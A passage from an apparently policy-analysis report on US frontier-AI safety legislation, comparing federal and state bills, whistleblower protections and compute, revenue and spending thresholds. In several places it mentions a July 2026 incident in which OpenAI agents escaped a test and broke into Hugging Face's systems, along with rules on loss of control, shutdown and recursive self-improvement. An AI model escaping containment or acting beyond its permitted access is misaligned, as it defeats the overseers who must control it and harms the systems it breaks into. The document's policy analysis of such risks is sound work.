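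In some ways the bill is stricter than the state laws it would displace. Unlike SB 53, it would require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This would include an escape like the one at Hugging Face, if the model was above the compute threshold. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend it provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. States could no longer write such rules, but state attorneys general who opt in would receive reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

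Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, considers it the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it licenses evaluators and leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute, which should make it easier to update.

The federal proposal would let the official in charge raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If most dangerous models in 2029 needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them, and any state that tried to regulate them would face an argument that federal law preempts its rules. This is a serious weakness because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude releases were already below that threshold.

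Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes since June but objected to the timing. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, says that preemption would start at once, while the market for licensed evaluators would take years to build. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties would, on Carson's reading, end that day. The Commerce Department's rules on safety frameworks would be due at the end of August, and large developers would not have to publish a framework before March 2028, so for a year nobody could require one.

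The group also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft protected them. It disliked the standard for an acceptable model, which is that the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A developer that stands to earn billions from a release would be the first to judge whether they do.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 would preempt much of the same state law. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety and civil-rights laws. In place of the overridden rules, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator so long as the payment didn't depend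 on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, while FRONTIER's summary doesn't mention state suspension orders. AB 1, one of the bills introduced in California in December, would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. That power almost certainly would not survive under Anthropic's draft. It might survive under FRONTIER, although a court could still find that it conflicts with the federal system.

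Commerce would need a federal court order to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and no other agency could intervene. Under FRONTIER, the secretary could act first and the developer would then go to court. This process is faster in an emergency but easier for a hostile administration to abuse.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order than it is today, because existing law at least allows a state court to grant one. By preempting state law and adding only a weak federal power, the bill could leave the public with less protection than no bill at all.

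Critics also found the draft too rigid. Under it, neither Commerce nor the states could ever set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Hashim credits the draft with improving on FRONTIER in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

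Anthony Cimino answered for Anthropic within days. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, and he suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. He thereby conceded the objection about state courts, or at least the problem with the wording, but left open whether Anthropic would accept federal standards for evaluators.

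The three proposals compare as follows:

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | Discussion draft | Introduced 23 July 2026; no floor vote | Leaked draft; Anthropic is revising it |
| State law displaced | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar rules, plus state orders to suspend a model |
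| Evaluators | Mandatory outside audits | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |

### Has leaving it to Congress worked?

Supporters of federal rules have a better case in 2026 than they had in 2024. Congress now has a detailed bill, FRONTIER, with sponsors from both parties, including two Californians. It would give developers across the country the same duties, offer emergency powers that no state has used, and let one agency work with the intelligence services. Other governments would also know whom to negotiate with. Representative Peters, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said the drafting process "worked" and that FRONTIER would replace "a fifty-state patchwork".

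The main argument against waiting for federal rules is that Congress has been slower than California. California enacted SB 53 thirteen months after OpenAI's letter, while Congress had enacted no safety duties for frontier developers twenty-seven months after it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that FRONTIER went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before the next Congress starts, which Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says is on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. It would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Axios reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

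The federal proposals also draw heavily on state law. FRONTIER uses SB 53's compute threshold, and both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft use SB 53's casualty and damage figures to define a catastrophe. If every state had waited for Congress, the drafters would have had no state law to copy. The industry would also have had less reason to want a federal law, since trade groups are asking for federal action partly because of the patchwork of state laws.

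OpenAI was probably right that one national law would be better than several state laws, but wrong that California should have waited for one. Waiting would have left frontier developers without any safety duties in American law through 2025 and 2026. The remaining risk is that a federal law cancels the state duties before its own take effect. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

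## What whistleblowers and employees said

Any law on frontier AI depends on facts that mostly only the developer knows. Outsiders can rarely check a developer's estimate of what a training run cost. Developers also choose most of their own safety tests, see the results first, and can keep quiet about a near-miss that hurts nobody. Their employees often know about the costs, test results and near-misses.

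Ordinary whistleblower law gives those employees limited protection. California's general statute covers every industry, but only people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, conduct that creates new AI risks often breaks no law. Suppose a company cut the testing of a model from three weeks to four days to beat a competitor's release. In 2024 no California law set a minimum testing period, so the company could probably have legally fired an engineer for telling the attorney general.

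### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, reports that he expected to lose vested equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing their equity. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, which also prohibited them from acknowledging that the agreements existed.

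Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he hadn't known about the equity provision. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement, and released most former staff from theirs. The allegation about these terms is the best-supported one AI insiders made that year, because OpenAI changed the terms in response. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, and began removing them that June.

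In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements illegally stopped employees from warning regulators. The commission has not announced any action. In a letter to Altman the same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan said OpenAI appeared to be putting commercial success ahead of transparency and safety.

### The right to warn

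On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly committee quoted it two weeks later at the start of its analysis of SB 1047. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They asked the companies to:

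- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks openly, so long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could misjudge a risk and publish something that helps competitors or attackers. The signers agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not explicitly protect employees who go public.

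All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working at one of the companies. The OpenAI employees' anonymity fits the signers' claim that people feared retaliation, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have retaliated.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had an anonymous hotline. Google didn't respond to reporters. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University center, criticized the signers for writing about legal agreements instead of warning about the dangers. The letter doesn't describe specific incidents, but people bound by confidentiality agreements can't easily do so, and Kokotajlo was still bound by the one he had signed when he joined OpenAI.

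### Saunders and Kokotajlo answer OpenAI

William Saunders, another signer, spent three years at OpenAI, where he worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. On 23 August, two days after OpenAI came out against SB 1047, he and Kokotajlo sent Governor Newsom and the leaders of the legislature their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" them. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

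They supported this with allegations besides the exit agreements. They wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, violating its own safety procedures. They also wrote that it had claimed strict internal security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

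They answered OpenAI's case for leaving regulation to the federal government in four ways:

- The federal measures that OpenAI preferred didn't protect whistleblowers and wouldn't stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- Congress was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, and could still override California's law if it ever did.
- OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would have made it prove that it was keeping those promises.
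- OpenAI had also predicted that the EU's AI Act would drive developers away, and it hadn't.

Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had listed specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial. They disagreed with some of those changes but thought this was how a company should take part in legislation. They thought OpenAI had instead chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses".

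An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends. The two men's letter is weakest where it attacks OpenAI's motives. A company can sincerely want federal rules and still oppose a state bill, and neither man claimed to have seen internal discussions about SB 1047. Their factual replies have held up better, since most of the federal measures OpenAI preferred soon ended and Congress has still not imposed safety duties on frontier developers.

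Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the required approval. He said SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. When asked about the incident and its treatment of whistleblowers, OpenAI said its policies protect employees' right to raise issues, a reply that doesn't address the incident.

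Kokotajlo was probably wrong about what the bill would have done. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4's training cost was too low for it to be a covered model, and SB 1047's whistleblower rules applied only to developers of covered models and their contractors. A threshold that excludes some models can also exclude employees who have something to report.

Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Lawmakers would need internal security records to check this. He also said OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", a judgment OpenAI's managers would presumably dispute. He thought it plausible that somebody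 could build AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work in as little as three years.

### Employees against their employers

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, a much larger group of current and former employees of AI companies supported it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and add reasonable safeguards.

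Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signers, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113. People may have added their names during the day, and some signers were anonymous. Tech.co cites a San Francisco Standard count of 37 signers who worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

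Those 37 signers are the most informative group because they disagreed with their employers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, risked less by signing because Anthropic had cautiously favored the amended bill and Musk supported it.

The letter doesn't show what most employees thought. If 5 percent of the staff at a company of 2,000 want stricter rules, those 100 people could produce an impressive letter even if the other 1,900 disagree. The number of signatures can also understate support, because some employees who agree are afraid to sign. A confidential survey of all staff would have been better evidence, but no one seems to have published one.

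### Who could report what

Whistleblower protection was one of the least controversial parts of SB 1047. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters to lawmakers about the bill but said little about that provision, according to The Markup. The laws that followed still had narrower whistleblower protections.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, early version | RAISE Act, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
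| Who | Employees of developers and of their contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical harm | No clause |
| What | Violations of the bill; a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Violations of the law; a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | No clause |
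| To whom | Attorney general or labor commissioner | Attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Attorney general or the developer | No clause |
| Remedy | Court order | Court order, legal fees and other Labor Code remedies | Court order; up to $10,000 for the employee | No clause |

The version of SB 1047 in the Assembly committee's June analysis let employees report only that the developer was breaking the bill's rules. The committee recommended broader protection, and the drafters then let employees report a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. This met the main legal complaint in the right-to-warn letter. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* adds that the rules would also have bound the developer's contractors, so a testing firm could not have silenced its own staff.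 Officials could have published a redacted complaint if that served the public.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects employees who report catastrophic risk only if they are "covered", meaning "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower statute.

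SB 53 gave employees more violations to report by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and not mislead the public about doing so. If a framework commits a developer to three weeks of testing and managers allow four days, any employee can now report it. But an employee has much less basis for a report if the framework requires only "appropriate" testing, so a developer can limit what its staff can report by writing a vague framework.

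SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models. For an employee's report of danger to be protected when nobody has broken a law, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and the harm must arise from a single incident. As LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the casualty threshold. An engineer who finds that a model gives unusually good advice on growing pathogens can't calculate a death toll, and may keep quiet.

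SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than most of its other provisions. Most of the bill's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but covered employees can report a catastrophic danger from any general-purpose model if their company has trained, or started training, at least one model above that threshold. A safety researcher at such a company could report a danger from a smaller model that needed no published risk assessment.

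Outsiders may not know which companies are frontier developers. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known ones. Someone at another company who wanted to report a danger might first have had to find out how much compute their employer had used for training.

The remedies for covered employees are fairly strong. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that their report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees. The fine is only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but an employee who wins can also recover damages and legal fees.

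Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel.

An early version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, had the broadest definition of an employee in the table. The final law has no whistleblower clause. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment signed in March 2026 removed it, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says an earlier amendment had already done so. MultiState is probably right, because it reported the removal in January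 and explained it separately from the governor's changes.

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. LawAI's comparison of the two states largely supports this. New York's general law is broader than SB 53 in that it protects contractors, and also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even if no one has broken a law. But most major developers are in California, so New York's law won't help most of the people who might use it.

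### The federal bill and the threat of preemption

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. It would protect workers anywhere in the country who report AI risks, including security vulnerabilities, in good faith. Companies could not use non-disclosure agreements or forced arbitration to block their claims, and a worker who lost a job could recover double back pay and legal fees. AIWI described the act as still moving through Congress in 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the next Congress starts.

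In December 2025, as Congress and the White House considered overriding state AI laws, a coalition led by the National Whistleblower Center objected on behalf of insiders. Its letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), has Kokotajlo, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among its signers. They argued that preemption would remove three things:

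1. state safety standards for AI
2. protection for employees who report violations of those standards
3. protection for employees who report catastrophic risks when no one has broken a law

The second loss could occur even if Congress left every state whistleblower statute in place. Canceling the rules whose violation employees can report would make those statutes ineffective. The coalition supported Grassley's bill, but for this reason refused to accept it in exchange for preemption.

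In its strongest example, the coalition wrote that legal protection for an OpenAI employee might have saved a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a danger to one person, so the example supports broader state laws more than the one California had just passed.

The FRONTIER Act is close to what the coalition feared, because it would override state safety rules without giving whistleblowers a federal reporting channel. Trahan, who had pressed Altman about OpenAI's openness in 2024, is one of its sponsors.

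### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports.

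Robinson's job makes him an especially well-placed critic, because the public and regulators rely on those reports to learn what OpenAI's tests found. But outsiders can't check whether a culture is "broken" without examples. Coxon's criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry between companies, because he criticizes both his own employer and its main competitor.

After California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December, some employees welcomed the bills under their own names while still in their jobs. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both and that his colleague Leo Gao was "very excited". Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. Roon, a pseudonymous poster who has worked at OpenAI, liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its limits on research computing.

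These were quick reactions, and Wolfe said his was based on what he had heard about the bills. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, so he may have selected people who agree. Still, no current OpenAI employee would sign by name a June 2024 letter that asked only for the freedom to criticize, while by December 2026 at least two were publicly backing bills that would restrict their own company.

### How far to trust insiders

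Insiders have better access than any outside critic, but those who think their company is careless are more likely to resign and speak than those who are satisfied. Confidentiality rules also often force them to give conclusions without the evidence. Their next jobs can raise questions about their impartiality. Saunders praised Anthropic in 2024 and now works there, as does Daniel Ziegler, who helped organize the right-to-warn letter. OpenAI answered a later letter from former staff by noting that some signers worked at Anthropic. According to Fortune, the group replied that none of the signers who had worked at OpenAI worked at Anthropic.

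If an employee later joins a rival, that is weak evidence against what they said earlier, because someone who leaves over safety would naturally look for a company they trust more. Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his family's wealth for the right to criticize OpenAI. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken about risk.

Specific claims deserve the most weight because others can check them. The allegations about exit agreements proved right, and the prediction that Congress wouldn't act soon has held so far. The claim that OpenAI's precautions weren't ready for truly dangerous systems gained support in July 2026, when the company's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One escape doesn't prove the general claim, but it is the kind of failure Saunders and Kokotajlo had predicted. The broader charges of recklessness and bad faith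 remain matters of opinion.

SB 53 should produce more evidence. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly, anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. These summaries will give the public a first idea of how often people inside these companies see something they think the state should know about.

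## What lawmakers used after SB 1047

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and finished the report in June. The group took no position on any bill but gave legislators a way to think about thresholds.

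### The California Report's advice

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort thresholds by what they measure:

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Number of employees, or revenue | US businesses with 10 or fewer employees can skip some injury records |
| The cost of development | Training compute, or money spent on it | Plants need a permit if they emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
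| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU has extra rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users |

Their main advice is to pick the measure that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare startups can use head count or revenue. One that wants to stop people from misusing a dangerous ability should test models for that ability.

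Practical problems can override this. Test scores are available only after training, too late for any rule about how to train. Some quantities have no agreed method of measurement, and there are others that outsiders can't check. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and warn of widespread "null compliance". When a company stays silent under such a rule, nobody outside can tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, because the developer normally counts its own operations.

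They are wary of measures based on generic facts about a company, such as headcount or revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have few employees relative to their importance, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model. A revenue test can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

They say nobody should use training compute alone, but that it may work as an easy first filter. They still prefer it to training cost, which they consider hard to compare between developers. This counts against SB 1047's dollar threshold, for the pricing reasons given earlier. Tests of a model's abilities and evidence of its real-world impact fit the purpose of safety laws best, but there is no agreement on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

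Legislators should also be able to replace a measure, not only change its threshold. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. Its regulator can consider factors other than the 10^25 FLOP threshold, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria.

This advice is sensible, but it includes no figures, and its support for using revenue to spare startups conflicts with its claim that generic company measures are "generally undesirable". A legislature can avoid this conflict, as California did in SB 53, by using compute to identify the relevant developers and revenue to decide which of them can bear heavy duties.

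### SB 53: compute first, then revenue

According to the California Assembly's analyses, an earlier draft of the bill defined a "large developer" by compute alone. In the summer of 2025, a committee added a test of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Under the final law, anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with light duties. The law raised the revenue figure to $500 million and uses it only to determine which of these developers have heavy duties.

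Two invented companies show the difference. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Yearly revenue | Committee's version | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | Not a large developer, so outside its duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Light duties |

The final version was easier on medium-sized companies and slightly harder on small ones. The split between light and heavy duties answers the startup objection well. It also partly answers the complaint that SB 1047 treated all developers alike, although a developer's duties still don't depend on what customers do with its model.

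The revenue test counts the total revenue of a company and its affiliates for the previous calendar year, so a laboratory owned by Google can't qualify as small. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing startup gets a grace period. If its revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $1.5 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer only in January 2028, and by then it may have released several models.

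The committee also wanted developers to state "capability thresholds", levels of dangerous ability at which they would take extra precautions. Large developers must now include these in their frameworks. Whether a developer must test therefore depends on how much compute it uses, and what happens next depends on the test results, much as the working group recommended. But each developer sets its own capability thresholds and can comply even if it sets them too high.

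SB 53 does not cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it places only light requirements on well-funded companies without revenue. The drafters acknowledged as much in the finding mentioned earlier, recorded by AGORA, that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Legislators returned to the subject less than 15 months later.

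### The RAISE Act: spending, then revenue

Few states proposed designs of their own. MultiState (2025) had tracked 1,102 state AI bills that year, of which only a dozen were safety bills of this kind, compared with 320 on deepfakes. New York's RAISE Act was the most important state safety bill outside California. The legislature passed it in June 2025, the month the California working group finished, and it kept SB 1047's idea of a cost threshold.

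In that version, a frontier model was either

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million, or
- a model made by distilling such a model, at a computing cost above $5 million.

The duties applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

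The distillation rule responded directly to the objection that a cheap model can gain the abilities of an expensive one, but the second condition limited its reach. A company that spent $8 million distilling someone else's model would have had a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer, because it would have needed 13 such models to pass $100 million. The rule mattered mainly for companies that the law already covered, since a large laboratory could not have escaped its duties by selling a small model distilled from its big one. This was still useful because small models often have the most users.

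The best reason to prefer a spending test to a revenue test is that the danger comes from what a company builds, and revenue measures what it sells. A spending test also applies during training, when precautions are most useful, whereas revenue may come years later or never. With the $100 million figure, lawmakers also made startups the same promise that Senator Wiener had made with SB 1047.

Under the 2025 version, a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but had nothing to sell would be a large developer if it spent $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to write a safety plan, report safety incidents and hold the model back if releasing it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

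New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, and in March 2026 an amendment replaced its test with California's. The same laboratory is now a frontier developer with no revenue, so it has only the light duties. It keeps that status however much it raises from investors, until its sales pass $500 million or a company with large sales takes control of it. Such a case is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, a startup that has raised billions, was founded on a plan to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

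In exchange, developers got one test for two states, which partly addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. It was a poor trade for safety, because New York could have copied California's duties while keeping its own spending test. A company can check in an afternoon whether either of two definitions covers it. California's test also had nothing like the distillation rule.

### Illinois

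SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July 2026, also concentrates on large developers, so it meets the startup objection in much the same way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The paper considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois law also requires yearly audits, so a company that publishes a safety plan isn't the only judge of whether it followed the plan.

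### Newsom's order and the November review

Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident. According to the governor's announcement, the order convened experts to recommend updates to California's laws and asked them how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The experts included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. The order also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws, SB 813 on organizations that verify the safety of AI systems and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors.

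The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting review in November. It recommends that California should:

- set baseline safety standards itself, instead of leaving them to companies
- require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment
- widen incident reporting
- require verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
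- be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models. Two years later, his administration wanted the state to have a power that the final bill didn't explicitly give even to the courts.

The announcement describes standards that "all AI companies must follow". This probably means all companies that build frontier models, and the legislators who took up the review read it that way. Taken literally, the phrase would abolish thresholds and hold a two-person company to the same standards as OpenAI.

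The concern about recursive self-improvement also affects which threshold makes sense. If a company's own research is the danger, the harm can begin before the company releases or sells anything. Research spending is then a much better basis for a threshold than revenue, which is nearly irrelevant. This is a good reason for the cost thresholds that returned in December.

### AB 1: a lower line and a new cost test

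AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. Its strongest requirements would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

AB 1's $100 million threshold would apply to a year of research spending, whereas SB 1047's applied to the cost of computing for one model. A developer therefore couldn't stay under AB 1's threshold by splitting a training run in two or moving money from training into synthetic data. If AB 1 counts staff pay, as SB 27 does, a startup that spends $60 million on computing and employs 50 researchers at $1 million each would exceed the threshold with $110 million, even though none of its models could have met SB 1047's test.

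Testing AI spending instead of revenue covers well-funded labs with no sales. It also keeps a lower compute threshold from imposing heavy duties on high-revenue companies that spend relatively little on AI. Suppose a carmaker with $50 billion in revenue spends $30 million on AI in a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. With SB 53's revenue test and a 10^25 threshold, the carmaker would have the same heavy duties as OpenAI, which is the case Bommasani and colleagues warned about. Under AB 1, it would have only the lighter duties.

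AB 1's heavy duties are much stricter than SB 53's. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Mowshowitz adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. These duties would start at a fairly low level of spending. The $10 million compliance cost in the earlier example is 2 percent of revenue for the smallest company with heavy duties under SB 53, but 10 percent of the research budget for the smallest under AB 1. A company that size could probably pay, but the expense would be noticeable, and the startup objection has more force here than against any frontier law now in effect in California or New York.

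The lighter tier's duties may also grow. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, which costs little until something goes wrong. They would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, and Bauer-Kahan's office doesn't limit this duty to large developers in its description. If it applies to everyone above 10^25 operations, a startup with a $15 million training run might have to pay for a serious biological and cyber assessment. If the assessment cost $1.5 million, it would add 10 percent to the cost of the run. It might be worth the money, but Sacks could fairly object to the expense.

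### SB 27: a billion dollars a year

SB 27 has the highest cost threshold of these state bills. It would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, so it would hardly burden ordinary startups.

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe two restrictions the bill would place on these developers. Only a set percentage of their computing could go to frontier research, including training and experiments. For a set period after a model's last change, they also could not use it to automate their own research, though they could train it further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the period. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress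 in other ways.

A percentage cap affects companies with the same number of chips differently. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 chips. One uses 70,000 to serve customers and 30,000 for research, while the other has no customers and uses 95,000 for research. A 50 percent cap on research use changes nothing for the first, but the second must find another use for 45,000 chips. Among the companies covered, the cap would favor those with established products.

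The AI Futures Project supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors, but its main objection is that both restrictions apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer could continue its research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model below the threshold can outperform the older, larger models still available under a delay of several months.

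The strength of this complaint depends on the size of the older model. If it used 3 × 10^25 operations and the delay is six months, a new model just under 10^25 can match it only if developers become three times as efficient in that time, a rate of nine times a year. If the older model used 10^27 operations, they would need a hundredfold gain in six months. The yearly doubling used as an illustration earlier gives a gain of only 1.4 times in six months, so the delay would be effective in both cases. The complaint therefore assumes much faster progress. That is no longer a strange assumption now that AI is speeding up AI research, but the exemption is a bigger loophole for models just above the line than for the very largest.

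The coverage test has the same flaw. Only research on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion. A developer that spends $900 million on those and $600 million on smaller models has spent $1.5 billion on AI research and is still not covered. Lifland and colleagues list further ways around the bill:

- Startups could do research with a large developer's newest models, free of both restrictions, and the results could find their way back.
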